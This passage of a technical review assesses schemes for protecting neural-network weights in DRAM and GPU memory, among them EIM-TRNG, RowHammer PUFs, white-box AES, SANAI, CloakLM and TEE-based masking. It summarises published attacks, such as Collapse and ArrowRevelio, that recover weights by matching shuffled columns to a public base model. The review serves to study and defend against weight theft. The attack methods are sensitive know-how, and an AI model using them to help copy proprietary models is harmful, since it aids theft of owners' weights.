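| DR-STRaNGe | Works with other generators | 5–10 | 300–500 | About 100 |
| FracDRAM | Cells left half charged | 0.0175 | 15–20 | 20–40 |

EIM-TRNG is by far the slowest of the five generators in the table and uses the most energy. Its real delay may be much longer than the table shows, since hammering two rows a million times each takes about 100,000 microseconds. Zhou, Almalky and colleagues say an owner can do this work in advance, so it needn't slow down the running model. That's reasonable, because a 256-bit key doesn't require a fast generator.

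Some of the table's other figures are doubtful. Kim, Patel and colleagues reported that *D-RaNGe* reaches at most 717 Mb/s and uses 4,400 picojoules per bit, which are about a tenth of the table's speed and 2,200 times its energy figure. By their figures, EIM-TRNG uses at least 27 times as much energy as *D-RaNGe*, rather than 60,000 times, so the table's comparison is unfair to EIM-TRNG.

Bostancı, Olgun and colleagues (2022) designed *DR-STRaNGe* to manage other random number generators, and tested it with *D-RaNGe* and *QUAC-TRNG*. It predicts when the memory will be idle, generates random numbers in those periods and keeps them in a buffer in the memory controller, not in DRAM, until a program needs them. The EIM-TRNG paper also describes DR-STRaNGe, incorrectly, as a generator that relies on cells losing their charge over time.

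The security column of the comparison contains short remarks that no experiments support. The remark for QUAC-TRNG is that its entropy is exposed. This may be partly right, because opening four rows together probably leaves the raw random bits in those rows until the generator overwrites them. An attacker who copied the bits before then could calculate the hash. *D-RaNGe* writes the original data back after every read, so a later snapshot wouldn't contain the random bits.

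Yüksel, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *In-DRAM True Random Number Generation Using Simultaneous Multiple-Row Activation*, generated random numbers by opening up to 32 rows at once in 96 DDR4 chips. The output passed the NIST tests, and the eight-row version was up to 1.99 times as fast as QUAC-TRNG. The method worked on every SK Hynix module they tried but on none of the Samsung or Micron chips. RowHammer does produce random flips in Samsung memory, but the too-early reads of *D-RaNGe* produce them much faster.

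### The security claim

Zhou, Almalky and colleagues accept that EIM-TRNG takes more time and energy than the alternatives, but argue that it offers stronger security. They write that "only obfuscated data is exposed" even to an attacker who can see all of DRAM. To reconstruct the weights, the attacker would have to know which bits flipped unpredictably or have access to the "internal mapping". They add that ordinary key-recovery methods don't work because the entropy is embedded in the page itself.

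The paper doesn't define "internal mapping", which presumably refers to the order of the shuffled pages. It also doesn't estimate how many possibilities an attacker would have to try.

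## Can randomness in the data take the place of a key?

However random the flips were, the number of possibilities an attacker has to try has an upper limit that depends on what the owner keeps outside DRAM. This is because every such scheme has to let the owner recover the weights.

### The limit on what DRAM can hide

Let W be the original weights and C the full contents of DRAM. Let K be everything else that the owner's processor needs to recover W, such as a cipher key, a list of flips or a page map in on-chip storage. H(X | Y) means the entropy of X for someone who already knows Y. If the owner recovers the weights exactly, C and K together leave no doubt about them:

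H(W | C, K) = 0.

An attacker who reads all of DRAM knows C but not K. Their uncertainty about W alone can't exceed their uncertainty about W and K together, so

H(W | C) ≤ H(W, K | C).

The uncertainty about the pair is the uncertainty about K plus any doubt about W that would remain if the attacker learned K. That second part is zero:

H(W, K | C) = H(K | C) + H(W | C, K) = H(K | C).

Reading C can't increase the average uncertainty about K, which gives

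H(W | C) ≤ H(K | C) ≤ H(K).

The attacker is never more uncertain about the weights than about K. The same limit applies to min-entropy, because an attacker who runs the owner's recovery method with the most likely value of K will get the right weights at least as often as that guess is right.

If K is empty, the limit is zero. The attacker needs only as much computing power as the owner, because they can follow the same procedure.

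Settling for approximate weights doesn't avoid the limit. Networks tolerate small errors, so an owner could leave some random flips uncorrected and would not need to record them. The owner would then be running the damaged model, and a thief who copied it would have a model that works equally well.

### Why a short key works with a cipher

The limit seems to rule out ciphers too. A 16 GB model contains up to 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits, and a 256-bit key leaves at most 256 bits of uncertainty about the whole model. To hide every bit perfectly, the owner would need a one-time pad, which XORs each bit of data with a fresh random bit. The pad would be as long as the model, so it wouldn't fit on the chip either.

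AES offers a weaker guarantee, which depends on the attacker having limited computing power. The encrypted weights contain enough information to identify the real ones, because only the right key turns them into plausible numbers. An attacker with unlimited computing power could therefore find the weights by trying every key. An attacker with a billion machines, each trying a billion keys per second, would need about 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key, and vastly longer for 256-bit keys.

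This works only if AES has no shortcut, which nobody has proved. Confidence in AES rests on a long record of failed attacks. In more than 25 years of attempts, the best key-recovery attacks on AES-128 reached seven of its ten rounds (Sun, List and Zhang, 2026). In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a new attack on shortened versions of AES. According to The Hacker News (2026), it also covers seven rounds and needs an impractical number of chosen plaintexts. The attacker must select these plaintexts and have the owner encrypt them, but someone who only reads DRAM can't choose the weights.

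Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported on 2 December that AI companies had told US agencies about discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery a day later but wouldn't name the algorithms, so the public doesn't know whether AES is affected.

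### What does EIM-TRNG keep outside DRAM?

EIM-TRNG has to keep something outside DRAM, although its comparison table lists "No buffer/key". How much it can hide depends on whether K is the 256-bit segment in SRAM or a list of bit flips.

Suppose K is the 256-bit segment. The controller copies it from the encryption row, which stays in DRAM because it contains the altered weights. The attacker can therefore read those 256 bits and only needs to find their position. A segment can start at 65,281 places in an 8 KB row, and a 16 GB model fills about two million rows. That makes roughly 130 billion candidates, or 37 bits of uncertainty. At ten million candidates a second, a program could try them all in under four hours.

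If the segment includes eight unpredictable cells that each flip half the time, it has eight bits of entropy, but it has none for an adversary who has read the outcome in DRAM.

The attacker still doesn't know which of the eight cells flipped. If a cell is equally likely to flip from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0, the attacker can't learn anything about the original bit from the stored value. An owner who recorded those flips only on the chip would have a one-time pad for eight bits of the weights.

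Real cells probably leave the attacker with less uncertainty, because RowHammer mostly drains charge. *Intrinsic Rowhammer PUFs* found no flips at all when the cells started without charge. If a cell stores 1 as charge and can only flip from 1 to 0, an attacker who reads a 1 knows that the original was a 1. If the attacker reads a 0, the original could have been either value, but 0 is twice as likely as 1. On average, about 0.69 bits of uncertainty remain per cell, or 5.5 bits for all eight. The attacker needs to know which cells use charge for 1 and which for 0, but that layout is the same in all modules of the same type.

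### Ten flips in a page

A list of flipped positions looks stronger. Suppose that exactly ten of the 65,536 bits in an 8 KB page flipped, and that every set of ten positions is equally likely. The uncertainty is then

log₂ [65,536! / (10! × 65,526!)] ≈ 138 bits,

which is more than a 128-bit AES key provides. But after AES encryption, about half of the stored bits differ from the original, in no predictable pattern. After ten flips, 99.98 per cent of the bits are still correct.

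With 16-bit weights, at most ten of the page's 4,096 weights are wrong, or about 0.24 per cent. The DeepFreeze copies had 0.04 per cent of their weights wrong and lost almost no accuracy. A language model with six times that error rate might well fail if the attacker ran it unrepaired, because in bfloat16 about one flip in 16 would hit the top exponent bit and could produce an enormous number. But those weights are also the easiest to find. The attacker could set them to zero, or to their values in a public base model, and ignore most of the other flips without ever having to resolve the 138 bits.

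The figure of 138 bits is also correct only if every cell is equally likely to flip. In the older memory that Kim, Daly and colleagues tested, a row had at most about 40 susceptible cells. An attacker who has measured the module and knows which 40 they are has only about 850 million possible sets of ten to consider, or 30 bits of uncertainty.

The list is also large. At 138 bits per page, the list for a 16 GB model would take up about 34 MB, which is roughly a quarter of the largest cache on a Blackwell GPU and a million times the size of a 256-bit AES key. EIM-TRNG's 256-bit secret could hold the flips for fewer than two pages.

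Fresh randomness can even help an attacker who records a trace. Suppose the owner loads the same model three times into different rows, with ten new random flips per page each time. The attacker can take a majority vote on each bit across the three copies, which would leave only about one wrong bit in every 200 pages. Encrypting the model again under new AES keys wouldn't help the attacker in this way.

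### Original pages and page tables in DRAM

The calculations so far assume that nothing else in DRAM reveals the flips. EIM-TRNG's proposal to shuffle the original pages with the altered ones breaks this assumption if the originals stay in memory. An original page and its altered version would differ in perhaps ten bits, while two unrelated pages of weights would differ in thousands. The attacker could therefore easily find the pairs and XOR each pair to reveal every flip. They might not know which page was the original, but a wrong choice would leave only about ten wrong bits in that page.

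The page table causes a similar problem. Zhou, Almalky and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks the "internal mapping". They swapped page-table entries in their experiments, so the mapping may well be the page table itself, which an adversary who can see all of DRAM can normally read.

The owner could leave the table wrong on purpose and keep the list of swaps on the chip. Even with perfect compression, the list of 50 swaps for ResNet-20 would take about 509 bits, too many to fit in the 256-bit secret. The list also protects the model only until someone runs the model. An ordinary processor needs a correct page table to find the weights in the right order, so the software has to repair the table first. A snapshot taken afterwards includes the repaired table.

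Special hardware could keep the correct map on the chip and apply it there. For 16 GB of weights in 2 MB pages, the map would need only about 12 KB. But the map would be key material in an on-chip buffer, which EIM-TRNG is supposed to make unnecessary.

### The best case for embedded randomness

"No key" could mean only that there is no key in DRAM. EIM-TRNG is consistent with the limit if the owner records the flips only on the chip and erases the original pages. Embedding the randomness then has some advantages. An attacker who searches memory for an AES key schedule won't find one. The random bits also aren't queued in DRAM before use, because hammering mixes them with the weights as it creates them.

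The hidden bits could be safer than AES-encrypted ones. If a flip is truly random and its only record is on the chip, no amount of computing power or future discovery in mathematics will reveal the original bit from that page alone. But the owner has to record about one bit for every bit hidden this way. A 256-bit record would protect about 256 bits, or one in every 500 million bits of a 16 GB model.

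Zhou, Almalky and colleagues are also right that ordinary key recovery may not work, though the attacker may not need it. The scheme could still be useful against an attacker who infers a small part of the weight pages and sees nothing else. For an attacker who reads all of DRAM, the paper doesn't describe a K that is both small enough for its SRAM buffer and sufficient to recover the weights.

### Regenerating a key from the hardware

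Some devices regenerate their key when they need it instead of storing it. They use a physically unclonable function (PUF), a test whose result depends on tiny manufacturing differences between chips. This is consistent with the limit, because K is then a physical property of the chip, and a copy of the memory doesn't include it.

*Intrinsic Rowhammer PUFs* describes one that uses RowHammer on the PandaBoard, a small computer with 1 GB of DDR2 memory. Software fills a reserved region with a fixed pattern, suspends refresh, hammers for one or two minutes and records which cells flipped. The researchers tested three boards, measuring each 20 times per setting. When they compared two measurements from the same board, at least 94.5 per cent of the positions that flipped in either had flipped in both. A fuzzy extractor, an error-correction method that relies on some stored data, can correct the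 remaining differences so that the noisy measurements produce the same key every time.

In a 128 KB region, at least 30,994 of about a million cells flipped. The formula that gave 138 bits for ten flips gives about 0.19 bits of entropy per cell here, so around 85 bytes of memory would be enough for a 128-bit key. This estimate again assumes all positions are equally likely, and it doesn't allow for what the fuzzy extractor's stored data reveals.

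A PUF needs flips that repeat, but a random number generator needs unpredictable ones. Zhou, Almalky and colleagues claim "physically unclonable randomness" for EIM-TRNG, which seems to combine the two. If a cell behaves differently each time, nobody can regenerate its flip later, so the owner has to record it. The owner doesn't need to record the flip of a cell that behaves the same each time, but that flip isn't random, and anyone who can run the same test on the module can find it. EIM-TRNG might therefore work as a PUF, but only with its fixed flips.

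A RowHammer PUF also offers poor protection against an adversary who can read DRAM, because the test result appears there. A snapshot taken at another time would miss the result if the software had overwritten those rows, but a trace that covers the test would include it. PUFs in on-chip SRAM avoid this problem. They use the values their cells take at power-on, so the device usually has to generate the key at startup.

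*It's Hammer Time* (Zeitouni, Gens and Sadeghi, 2018) presents two remote attacks on DRAM PUFs and concludes that DRAM may not be suitable for PUFs. One attack predicts a PUF's responses after observing a few of them. The other uses RowHammer to change the responses. *RowHammer* (2019), a review of research on the effect, explains that hammering the rows around the reserved region causes extra flips at its edges, so the device no longer produces its usual fingerprint. If the weights depended on that fingerprint, this attack would lock the owner out of the model.

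### Guessing a key bit by bit

A secret, truly random key can still fail if the attacker can check guesses about small parts of it. The limit caps the uncertainty K can provide, not the work needed to overcome it.

In *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network*, Basak, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked a scheme for networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. Each of the network's three main layers has 512 columns of weights, grouped into 256 neighbouring pairs. A PUF supplies one bit per pair, and the owner swaps the two columns if the bit is 1. With a separate key for each layer, there are 2⁷⁶⁸ possible keys.

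The attacker has the altered weights, the architecture and 5,000 labelled images of handwritten digits. They start by assuming every key bit is 0. Then they try both values for the first bit, keep the one that gives the higher accuracy, and move on to the next. One pass through a 256-bit key takes 512 tests instead of 2²⁵⁶.

On average, this recovered 85 per cent of the key bits in about seven minutes. Accuracy rose from 58 to 93.5 per cent, compared with 96.5 per cent for the original model. Testing all 256 combinations for each group of eight bits took about an hour and recovered 87 per cent of the bits.

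The researchers used the same key for all three layers, so they didn't test the full 768-bit version. Separate keys would probably make the attack harder, since the other layers would still be in the wrong order while the attacker tested one. But the number of tests would still grow roughly in proportion to the key's length rather than doubling with every bit. The attack doesn't depend on where the device stores the weights, so it would work equally well on weights copied from DRAM.

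Designers often report how badly a model performs without its key. *Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures* (2025), for example, reports an accuracy below 15 per cent for models altered with PUF-derived keys. This measures how useful the model is to a thief who runs it unchanged, but not how hard it would be to work out the key.

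AES doesn't allow this kind of guessing, so an owner with a reliable PUF would do better to use its output as an AES key than as a list of columns to swap.

### Hiding a key in lookup tables

White-box cryptography is meant to hide a key inside a program that the attacker can read. If it worked, the owner could leave the encrypted weights and the whole decryption program in DRAM.

The usual method builds the key into lookup tables. One step of AES combines a data byte x with a key byte k and then applies S, a fixed and public substitution. The program can store the results for all 256 values of x in a table:

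T(x) = S(x ⊕ k).

The key byte k no longer appears by itself, but an attacker can still recover it from this table by reading the entry for x = 0, which is S(k), and reversing S. White-box designs therefore scramble each table's inputs and outputs, and the neighbouring tables undo the scrambling. A single table may then reveal nothing about the key, but attackers can analyse several together.

Attackers have extracted the keys from nearly every published white-box design. *WBSLT* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research from 2002 to 2025 and found 11 papers with concrete white-box designs for AES and similar ciphers. Attackers had extracted keys from all of them, usually soon after publication. *On the Security Goals of White-Box Cryptography* (2020) reports that attackers also recovered the keys from every AES program entered in the 2017 and 2019 WhibOx competitions, within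 a few days to several weeks.

Shi and colleagues propose a design that blurs the boundaries between tables, and their analysis suggests that it resists the known attacks. They acknowledge that no white-box design of this type has a formal security proof. Given the history, an owner should probably wait to see whether the design survives other researchers' attacks.

Even a perfectly hidden key wouldn't protect the weights. If the program, its tables and the encrypted weights are all in DRAM, K is empty. An attacker can copy the program and run it on the encrypted weights without learning the key, a technique known as code lifting. Shi and colleagues accept that white-box decryption can only make this more laborious. *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021), a study of encryption in chip-design software, warns that a white-box scheme secure only against key extraction might offer no security.

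It would also be slow. Shi and colleagues' optimised version of AES-128 encrypted at most 3.29 MB per second on the devices they tested, with tables of about 10 MB. If decryption ran at the same speed, a 16 GB model would take over 80 minutes. A server would be faster, but still too slow to decrypt the weights again for every token, so it would have to leave them decrypted in memory.

### SANAI protects weights without hiding them

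*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) uses keyed data inside the weights for a different purpose, to repair bit flips, including those that an attacker causes with RowHammer.

SANAI finds the layers most sensitive to errors. It protects the most significant bits of their weights with parity bits, extra bits that let a decoder locate and correct errors. It stores the parity bits in the least significant bits of less sensitive layers, so the model needs no extra memory. A secret key determines how SANAI encodes the parity bits. SANAI can also spread neighbouring weights over different groups, so that an attacker can't easily put more errors into one group than the decoder can correct.

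The repairs work well. Rahaman and colleagues cut ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.1 per cent by flipping 500 carefully chosen bits, and SANAI restored it to 94.9 per cent. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 160 flips cut the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 70 to 37 per cent, and SANAI restored it to 70 per cent.

None of this hides the weights. When there are no errors, the protected CIFAR models are as accurate as the originals to two decimal places, and they run unchanged in ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running neural networks. A thief who copies such a model from DRAM can use it immediately without the key.

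Rahaman and colleagues describe the key as light protection against piracy. With 3 per cent of the bits in the protected layers wrong, ResNet-18 had an accuracy of over 94 per cent with the right key and 44.6 per cent with a wrong one. With 8 per cent wrong, accuracy with the wrong key fell to chance. But the protection only affects a thief whose copy has errors in it, not one who can read all of DRAM. In their ethics statement, the researchers say they don't claim a cryptographic guarantee.

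The key may not stay secret from someone who reads all of DRAM either. In the hardware version of SANAI, the chip XORs each parity bit with a bit from a keyed generator before storing it. An attacker who has the weights can recalculate the parity and so work out the generator's output. The generator is a linear-feedback shift register, a circuit whose future output is easy to predict from enough of its past output. An attacker who could also write to memory might then forge parity that passes the check.

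An owner could reverse SANAI's purpose by storing the model with deliberate errors and using the key to correct them. The hidden parity would replace the long list of flips that EIM-TRNG needs, so a short key on the chip could be enough. Rahaman and colleagues don't propose this scheme, and it would need a much stronger generator. Most of the weights would still be readable, so a thief could try to repair the rest by retraining.

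## Can shuffled or masked weights be put back?

SANAI and EIM-TRNG's bit flips leave most weights readable. Other schemes move or change nearly all the weights and keep the record of the changes where the attacker can't read it. The often enormous number of possible arrangements protects the weights only if the attacker has to find the whole arrangement at once, and in most published schemes they can find it piece by piece.

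### Scattering pages in GPU memory

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, changes only where the weights sit in physical memory. It works with PyTorch and vLLM, two widely used programs for running and serving models. By default, these put the weights in mostly consecutive 2 MB pages. Before loading the model, CloakLM picks a random order and maps the pages in that order. The virtual addresses still work, so the model runs normally.

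CloakLM also loads the layers in random order, so an attacker recording the link between host and GPU can't assume the layers arrive in sequence. In the emulated Hermes attack, this alone cut the accuracy of the stolen two-class classifier from about 90 to about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Another measure fills the link with dummy traffic, which increases the time needed to copy 48 GB of GPU memory from 45 seconds to over 8 minutes. A patient attacker could still wait that long, since the weights stay in memory for as long as the service runs.

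The scattering itself works as intended. It cut the share of virtual address ranges in contiguous physical pages from 91.4 to 2.4 per cent for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and from 95.6 to 1.6 per cent for a Qwen 3 model with 14 billion. Scattering took about 1.5 seconds per GPU and didn't measurably slow the model afterwards. Eight hours had been enough to reconstruct 11 GB of an unprotected model, but in the same time Jain and colleagues couldn't reconstruct even 64 MB of a scattered one.

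Sixty-four megabytes is only 32 pages, but those pages can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways, roughly the number of 118-bit keys. The search worked on unprotected models because long runs of pages were already in the right order, which left few pieces to arrange.

Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". They assume an attacker who can't read the page map or control the serving host. The attack they tested only tries different page orders, without using a page's contents to work out where it belongs.

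If the owner fine-tuned a public base model, an attacker could use the base model to put shuffled pages back in order, because each page closely resembles one page of the base and no other. A 2 MB page holds about a million 16-bit weights, and a 16 GB model has about 7,600 pages. Comparing every page with every base page takes about 58 million comparisons. With 1,000 weights per comparison, that is 58 billion multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in less than a second. The attacker would need to know how the serving software arranges weights within its pages, but PyTorch and vLLM are open source.

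CloakLM can also scatter the pages again while the model runs. Jain and colleagues found that this added little overhead if they did it at most once every 1,000 passes. Reordering the pages could spoil a snapshot in progress, because the copy might miss some pages and contain others twice. But the contents of the pages stay the same, so the attacker could take another snapshot and fill in most of the gaps.

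EIM-TRNG's page swaps have the same weakness. Even a 4 KB page holds 2,048 16-bit weights, far more than the attacker needs to identify the page by comparing it with a base model.

### Altered weights that a GPU can still use

CloakLM has to leave the weights themselves unchanged because an ordinary GPU needs the real values for its calculations. Schemes that use a TEE can alter the weights because the TEE corrects the GPU's results. The GPU multiplies the input X by an altered matrix W′, and the TEE uses its secret to convert XW′ into XW.

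Adding a matrix R of random numbers to the weights W would make the GPU return XW + XR, and the TEE would have to subtract XR. Calculating XR takes as much work as calculating XW, so the TEE would gain nothing from using the GPU. Designers therefore look for alterations that take little computation to correct, and Zhou, Li and colleagues identify four kinds in the published schemes. The table gives the TEE's work for one token in a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, for which the full multiplication would take about 16.8 million steps.

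| Alteration | What it does to the weights | How the TEE corrects the result | Work for the TEE | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, Π | Puts the columns in a secret order | Restores the order | No arithmetic | TransLinkGuard |
| Scaling, D | Multiplies each column by its own secret number | Divides by the same numbers | 4,096 divisions | TSQP |
| Sparse mask, S | Changes a small fraction of the weights | Subtracts XS | One multiplication per changed weight | NNSplitter |
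| Low-rank mask, L | Adds to each column a different mixture of the same r secret columns | Subtracts XL | About 8,192 × r multiplications | LoRO |

An owner can combine all four, and Zhou, Li and colleagues show that every efficient combination has the form

W′ = (W + S + L)DΠ.

Repeating these alterations doesn't produce a new kind of alteration. Two permutations in a row amount to one permutation, and two scalings amount to one scaling. A sparse mask is still sparse after the owner reorders its columns, and the sum of two low-rank masks is another low-rank mask. An attack that works against this general form should therefore work against any scheme built from these parts.

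### Why the columns stay recognisable

Suppose a layer of a public base model has the columns (4, 1, 2), (1, 3, −1) and (−2, 2, 1). Fine-tuning changes them slightly, to (4.1, 1, 2), (1, 3.1, −1) and (−2, 2.1, 1). The owner multiplies them by 0.5, 3 and 2 respectively and moves the last column to the front. GPU memory then contains (−4, 4.2, 2), (2.05, 0.5, 1) and (3, 9.3, −3).

These numbers don't look much like the base model. But scaling by a positive number changes a column's length and not its direction, and a permutation changes only its place. The attacker can compare directions with the cosine similarity,

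cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 for two columns that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, whatever their lengths.

| Column in GPU memory | Similarity to (4, 1, 2) | Similarity to (1, 3, −1) | Similarity to (−2, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−4, 4.2, 2) | −0.28 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| (2.05, 0.5, 1) | 1.00 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| (3, 9.3, −3) | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

The correct matches are obvious, and they reveal the order of the columns. Comparing the lengths of matched columns reveals the approximate scaling. The column (−4, 4.2, 2) is 2.045 times as long as its match in the base model. Dividing it by 2.045 gives (−1.96, 2.05, 0.98), which is close to the real column, (−2, 2.1, 1).

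Matching is easier in a real layer, because two unrelated columns with thousands of entries are usually almost at right angles. Many layers in BERT-base have 768 columns. The attacker can identify each column separately, so recovering their secret order takes at most 768², or about 590,000, comparisons. The order has about 6,260 bits of entropy, more than 24 times as much as a 256-bit key, but that doesn't prevent this attack.

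Masks make matching harder but don't prevent it. A sparse mask changes too few entries to change a column's direction much. A mask of low rank r can change every column's direction a lot, but it leaves the part of each column outside its r directions unchanged.

### From partitioned models to ArrowCloak

Some TEE designs keep only part of the model inside the TEE. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested one design from each of five types. One kept only the last layer in the TEE, another the first four layers, and another the largest 1 per cent of the weights. The attacker combined the exposed weights with a public pretrained model, then trained the result on the victim's answers to a set of queries less than 1 per cent the size of the victim's training set.

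Hiding part of the model gave very little protection. The stolen copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as the copies an attacker could make when the whole model was inside the TEE, compared with 4.24 times when the model had no protection.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues blamed the practice of training the whole model on private data before deciding which weights to hide, because the private information may by then have spread through all the weights. Their alternative, TEESlice, keeps a public model unchanged, trains small additional pieces on the private data, and puts only those pieces in the TEE. An attacker who reads everything outside the TEE gets a model they could have downloaded anyway. Zhang, Gong and colleagues report that this was as secure as putting the whole model in the TEE and lost no accuracy. The owner has to build the model this way from the start.

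Other designers altered the exposed weights, mostly by permuting and scaling them. *Game of Arrows* (2025) showed that five of these schemes preserve the directions of the weight columns, as *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* recounts. The *Game of Arrows* attack, ArrowMatch, matches the columns to those of a public base model, as in the example above, then uses labelled queries to correct their lengths.

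*Game of Arrows* also proposed a repair called ArrowCloak. The owner scales each column wᵢ by a number pᵢ, adds a different multiple qᵢ of one shared secret column v, and shuffles the results. Each stored column is then

pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv.

In the example, let v be (0, 0, 10) and let the multiples be 3, −2 and 4. GPU memory now contains (−4, 4.2, 32), (2.05, 0.5, −19) and (3, 9.3, 37). The column (2.05, 0.5, −19) looks most like (1, 3, −1), which is the wrong match, so ArrowMatch fails.

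But v changes only the third entry of each column. An attacker who ignores that entry in both GPU memory and the base model gets the right matches again, each with a similarity of 1.00.

The real v usually affects every row, so the attacker has to find its direction first. ArrowRevelio, the attack in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, does this with singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which a matrix's columns vary most. A mask strong enough to disguise the columns also dominates the matrix, so its direction is easy to find. In tests on three models, the estimated direction was never more than 0.032 degrees off. The attack ignores that direction while it matches the columns. It then estimates each column's scale and mask, subtracts the mask and divides by the scale.

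ArrowRevelio needs only the base model and one copy of the altered weights. Across six combinations of model and task, it matched at least 99.92 per cent of the columns correctly. The three classifiers it recovered gave the same answers as the originals on 94.4 to 99.5 per cent of test inputs. For BERT-base, the whole attack took under 12 seconds.

ArrowCloak's designers argued that breaking it is as hard as solving Learning with Errors, the problem of finding a secret from many linear equations that are all slightly wrong. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard and base encryption schemes on it. To support their claim, the designers needed to prove that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve Learning with Errors. According to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, they instead rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to resemble Learning with Errors. This doesn't show that ArrowCloak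 is hard to break, because easy problems can look like special cases of hard ones.

The argument also assumed that the changes from fine-tuning behave like random errors with a bell-shaped distribution. ArrowRevelio built a model whose changes did follow that distribution, and still matched 99.9 per cent of its columns.

A natural fix is to use more than one mask column. The researchers tried this on a BERT-base model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They also calculated how much arithmetic the TEE would need, compared with doing all the protected multiplications itself.

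| Number of mask columns | Recovered model agrees with the original | TEE's correction work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

With 512 mask columns, the recovered model was no better than guessing, but the TEE had to do as much arithmetic as it would without a GPU. The attack still matched 99.98 per cent of the columns, but it failed to recover a working model because too much of each column lay in the masked directions.

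### Reused noise and shuffled activations

An attacker who sees both X and XW can solve for W, so some schemes disguise the activations as well. TransLinkGuard adds random noise m to certain inputs before it permutes them. The TEE later subtracts the effect of the noise, mW, from the GPU's result. Calculating mW for fresh noise is slow because the TEE has to multiply the noise by the whole weight matrix.

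Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) measured how much fresh noise slows inference in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*. A LLaMA-3 model with 8 billion weights took 187 seconds to produce its first token with fresh noise, and 3.6 seconds when the TEE prepared noise in advance. To prepare it, the TEE stores ten noise vectors and their products with W, then makes new noise by mixing the ten in random proportions.

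The number of mixtures is huge, but they all lie in the same ten-dimensional space. The attacker sends the TEE all-zero inputs, so only noise comes back. About ten samples are enough to work out the space, and the attacker can then filter the noise out of any later output. Next, the attacker sends inputs with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and sees where the 1 ends up. This reveals the secret permutation one position at a time.

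Recovering a layer's permutation took about 6 minutes for the 8-billion-weight model and about 100 minutes for one with 405 billion weights. The smaller model, once rebuilt, scored exactly the same as the original on a test of school mathematics. Preparing more noise vectors gave the owner little extra protection, since the attack time grew only in proportion to their number.

This attack doesn't use a public base model, but the attacker has to send chosen inputs to the TEE, which can't be done by reading memory alone. Saini and colleagues also ran it in simulation, on their own version of TransLinkGuard with precomputed noise. They argue that designers would need to precompute the noise to run a large language model at a useful speed, and their timings support that.

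Shuffling the activations has also failed in a related setting. Some cryptographic protocols let a client use a company's model without either side seeing the other's data. To save time, some of these protocols show the client the activations in a new random order for each query. A hundred activations have more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, so designers thought this was safe.

*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that matches shuffled activations between queries instead of guessing their order. Suppose one query gives the activations 0.31, −1.20 and 0.87, and a nearly identical one gives 0.8702, 0.3101 and −1.1999. The closest values clearly belong together. A language model's input consists of separate tokens, so the client can't change it by a tiny amount. The attack instead uses small random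 rounding errors in the protocol to produce nearly identical activations.

Once the attacker has put the activations from many queries in the same order, they can solve for the weights. The recovered rows and columns are still in an unknown order, but that order is consistent from layer to layer, so the model works as before. Li and colleagues extracted weights from GPT-2 and the small model Pythia-70m this way, with queries that cost about a dollar. The attacker here is a client who chooses the inputs, and so is also stronger than someone who only reads DRAM.

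### Collapse

In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues presented Collapse, an attack on the general form (W + S + L)DΠ. The owner renews the permutation Π, the scaling D and the low-rank mask L every few rounds, but keeps the same sparse mask S. The attacker saves several altered versions of each weight matrix W and needs at least four that they can line up.

To match the columns of two shuffled and masked versions, the attacker takes k columns from each and counts the independent directions among the 2k columns. If both sets come from the same k original columns, the count is k + 2r, because the weights contribute k directions and each version's rank-r mask contributes r. Each column in the second set that has no match in the first raises the count. With 32 columns and masks of rank 2, for example, a perfect match gives 36 directions, and one wrong column gives 37. The attacker swaps columns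 until the count reaches its minimum, then leaves out one column from each set at a time to find which columns correspond.

With four versions in the same order, the attacker can calculate the low-rank masks and subtract them, since the weights are the same in all four versions but these masks differ. This leaves W + S with its columns scaled and shuffled. The attacker matches these columns to the base model's by direction and corrects their lengths. Entries that still differ unusually from the base model probably belong to the sparse mask, so the attacker replaces them with the base values. The attacker then trains the result on at most 1 per cent as many labelled examples as the owner used.

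The table shows the percentage accuracy of the copies when the owner used all four alterations. The attacker had the same small amount of labelled data in each column. MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and SST-2 tests whether it can tell if a film review is positive.

| Model and task | Trained from the base model | Trained from the altered weights | After Collapse | Trained from the real weights |
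|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 images | 68.4 | 0.9 | 90.6 | 90.4 |
| BERT-Base, MNLI | 45.8 | 32.0 | 83.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 72.4 | 33.3 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SST-2 | 69.5 | 51.4 | 94.9 | 96.7 |
| Average of ten combinations | 62.5 | 39.7 | 90.0 | 91.1 |

Each figure comes from a single run, but all ten combinations show the same pattern. Collapse did about as well against five published schemes, including NNSplitter, TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak, with averages of 90.3 to 90.6 per cent.

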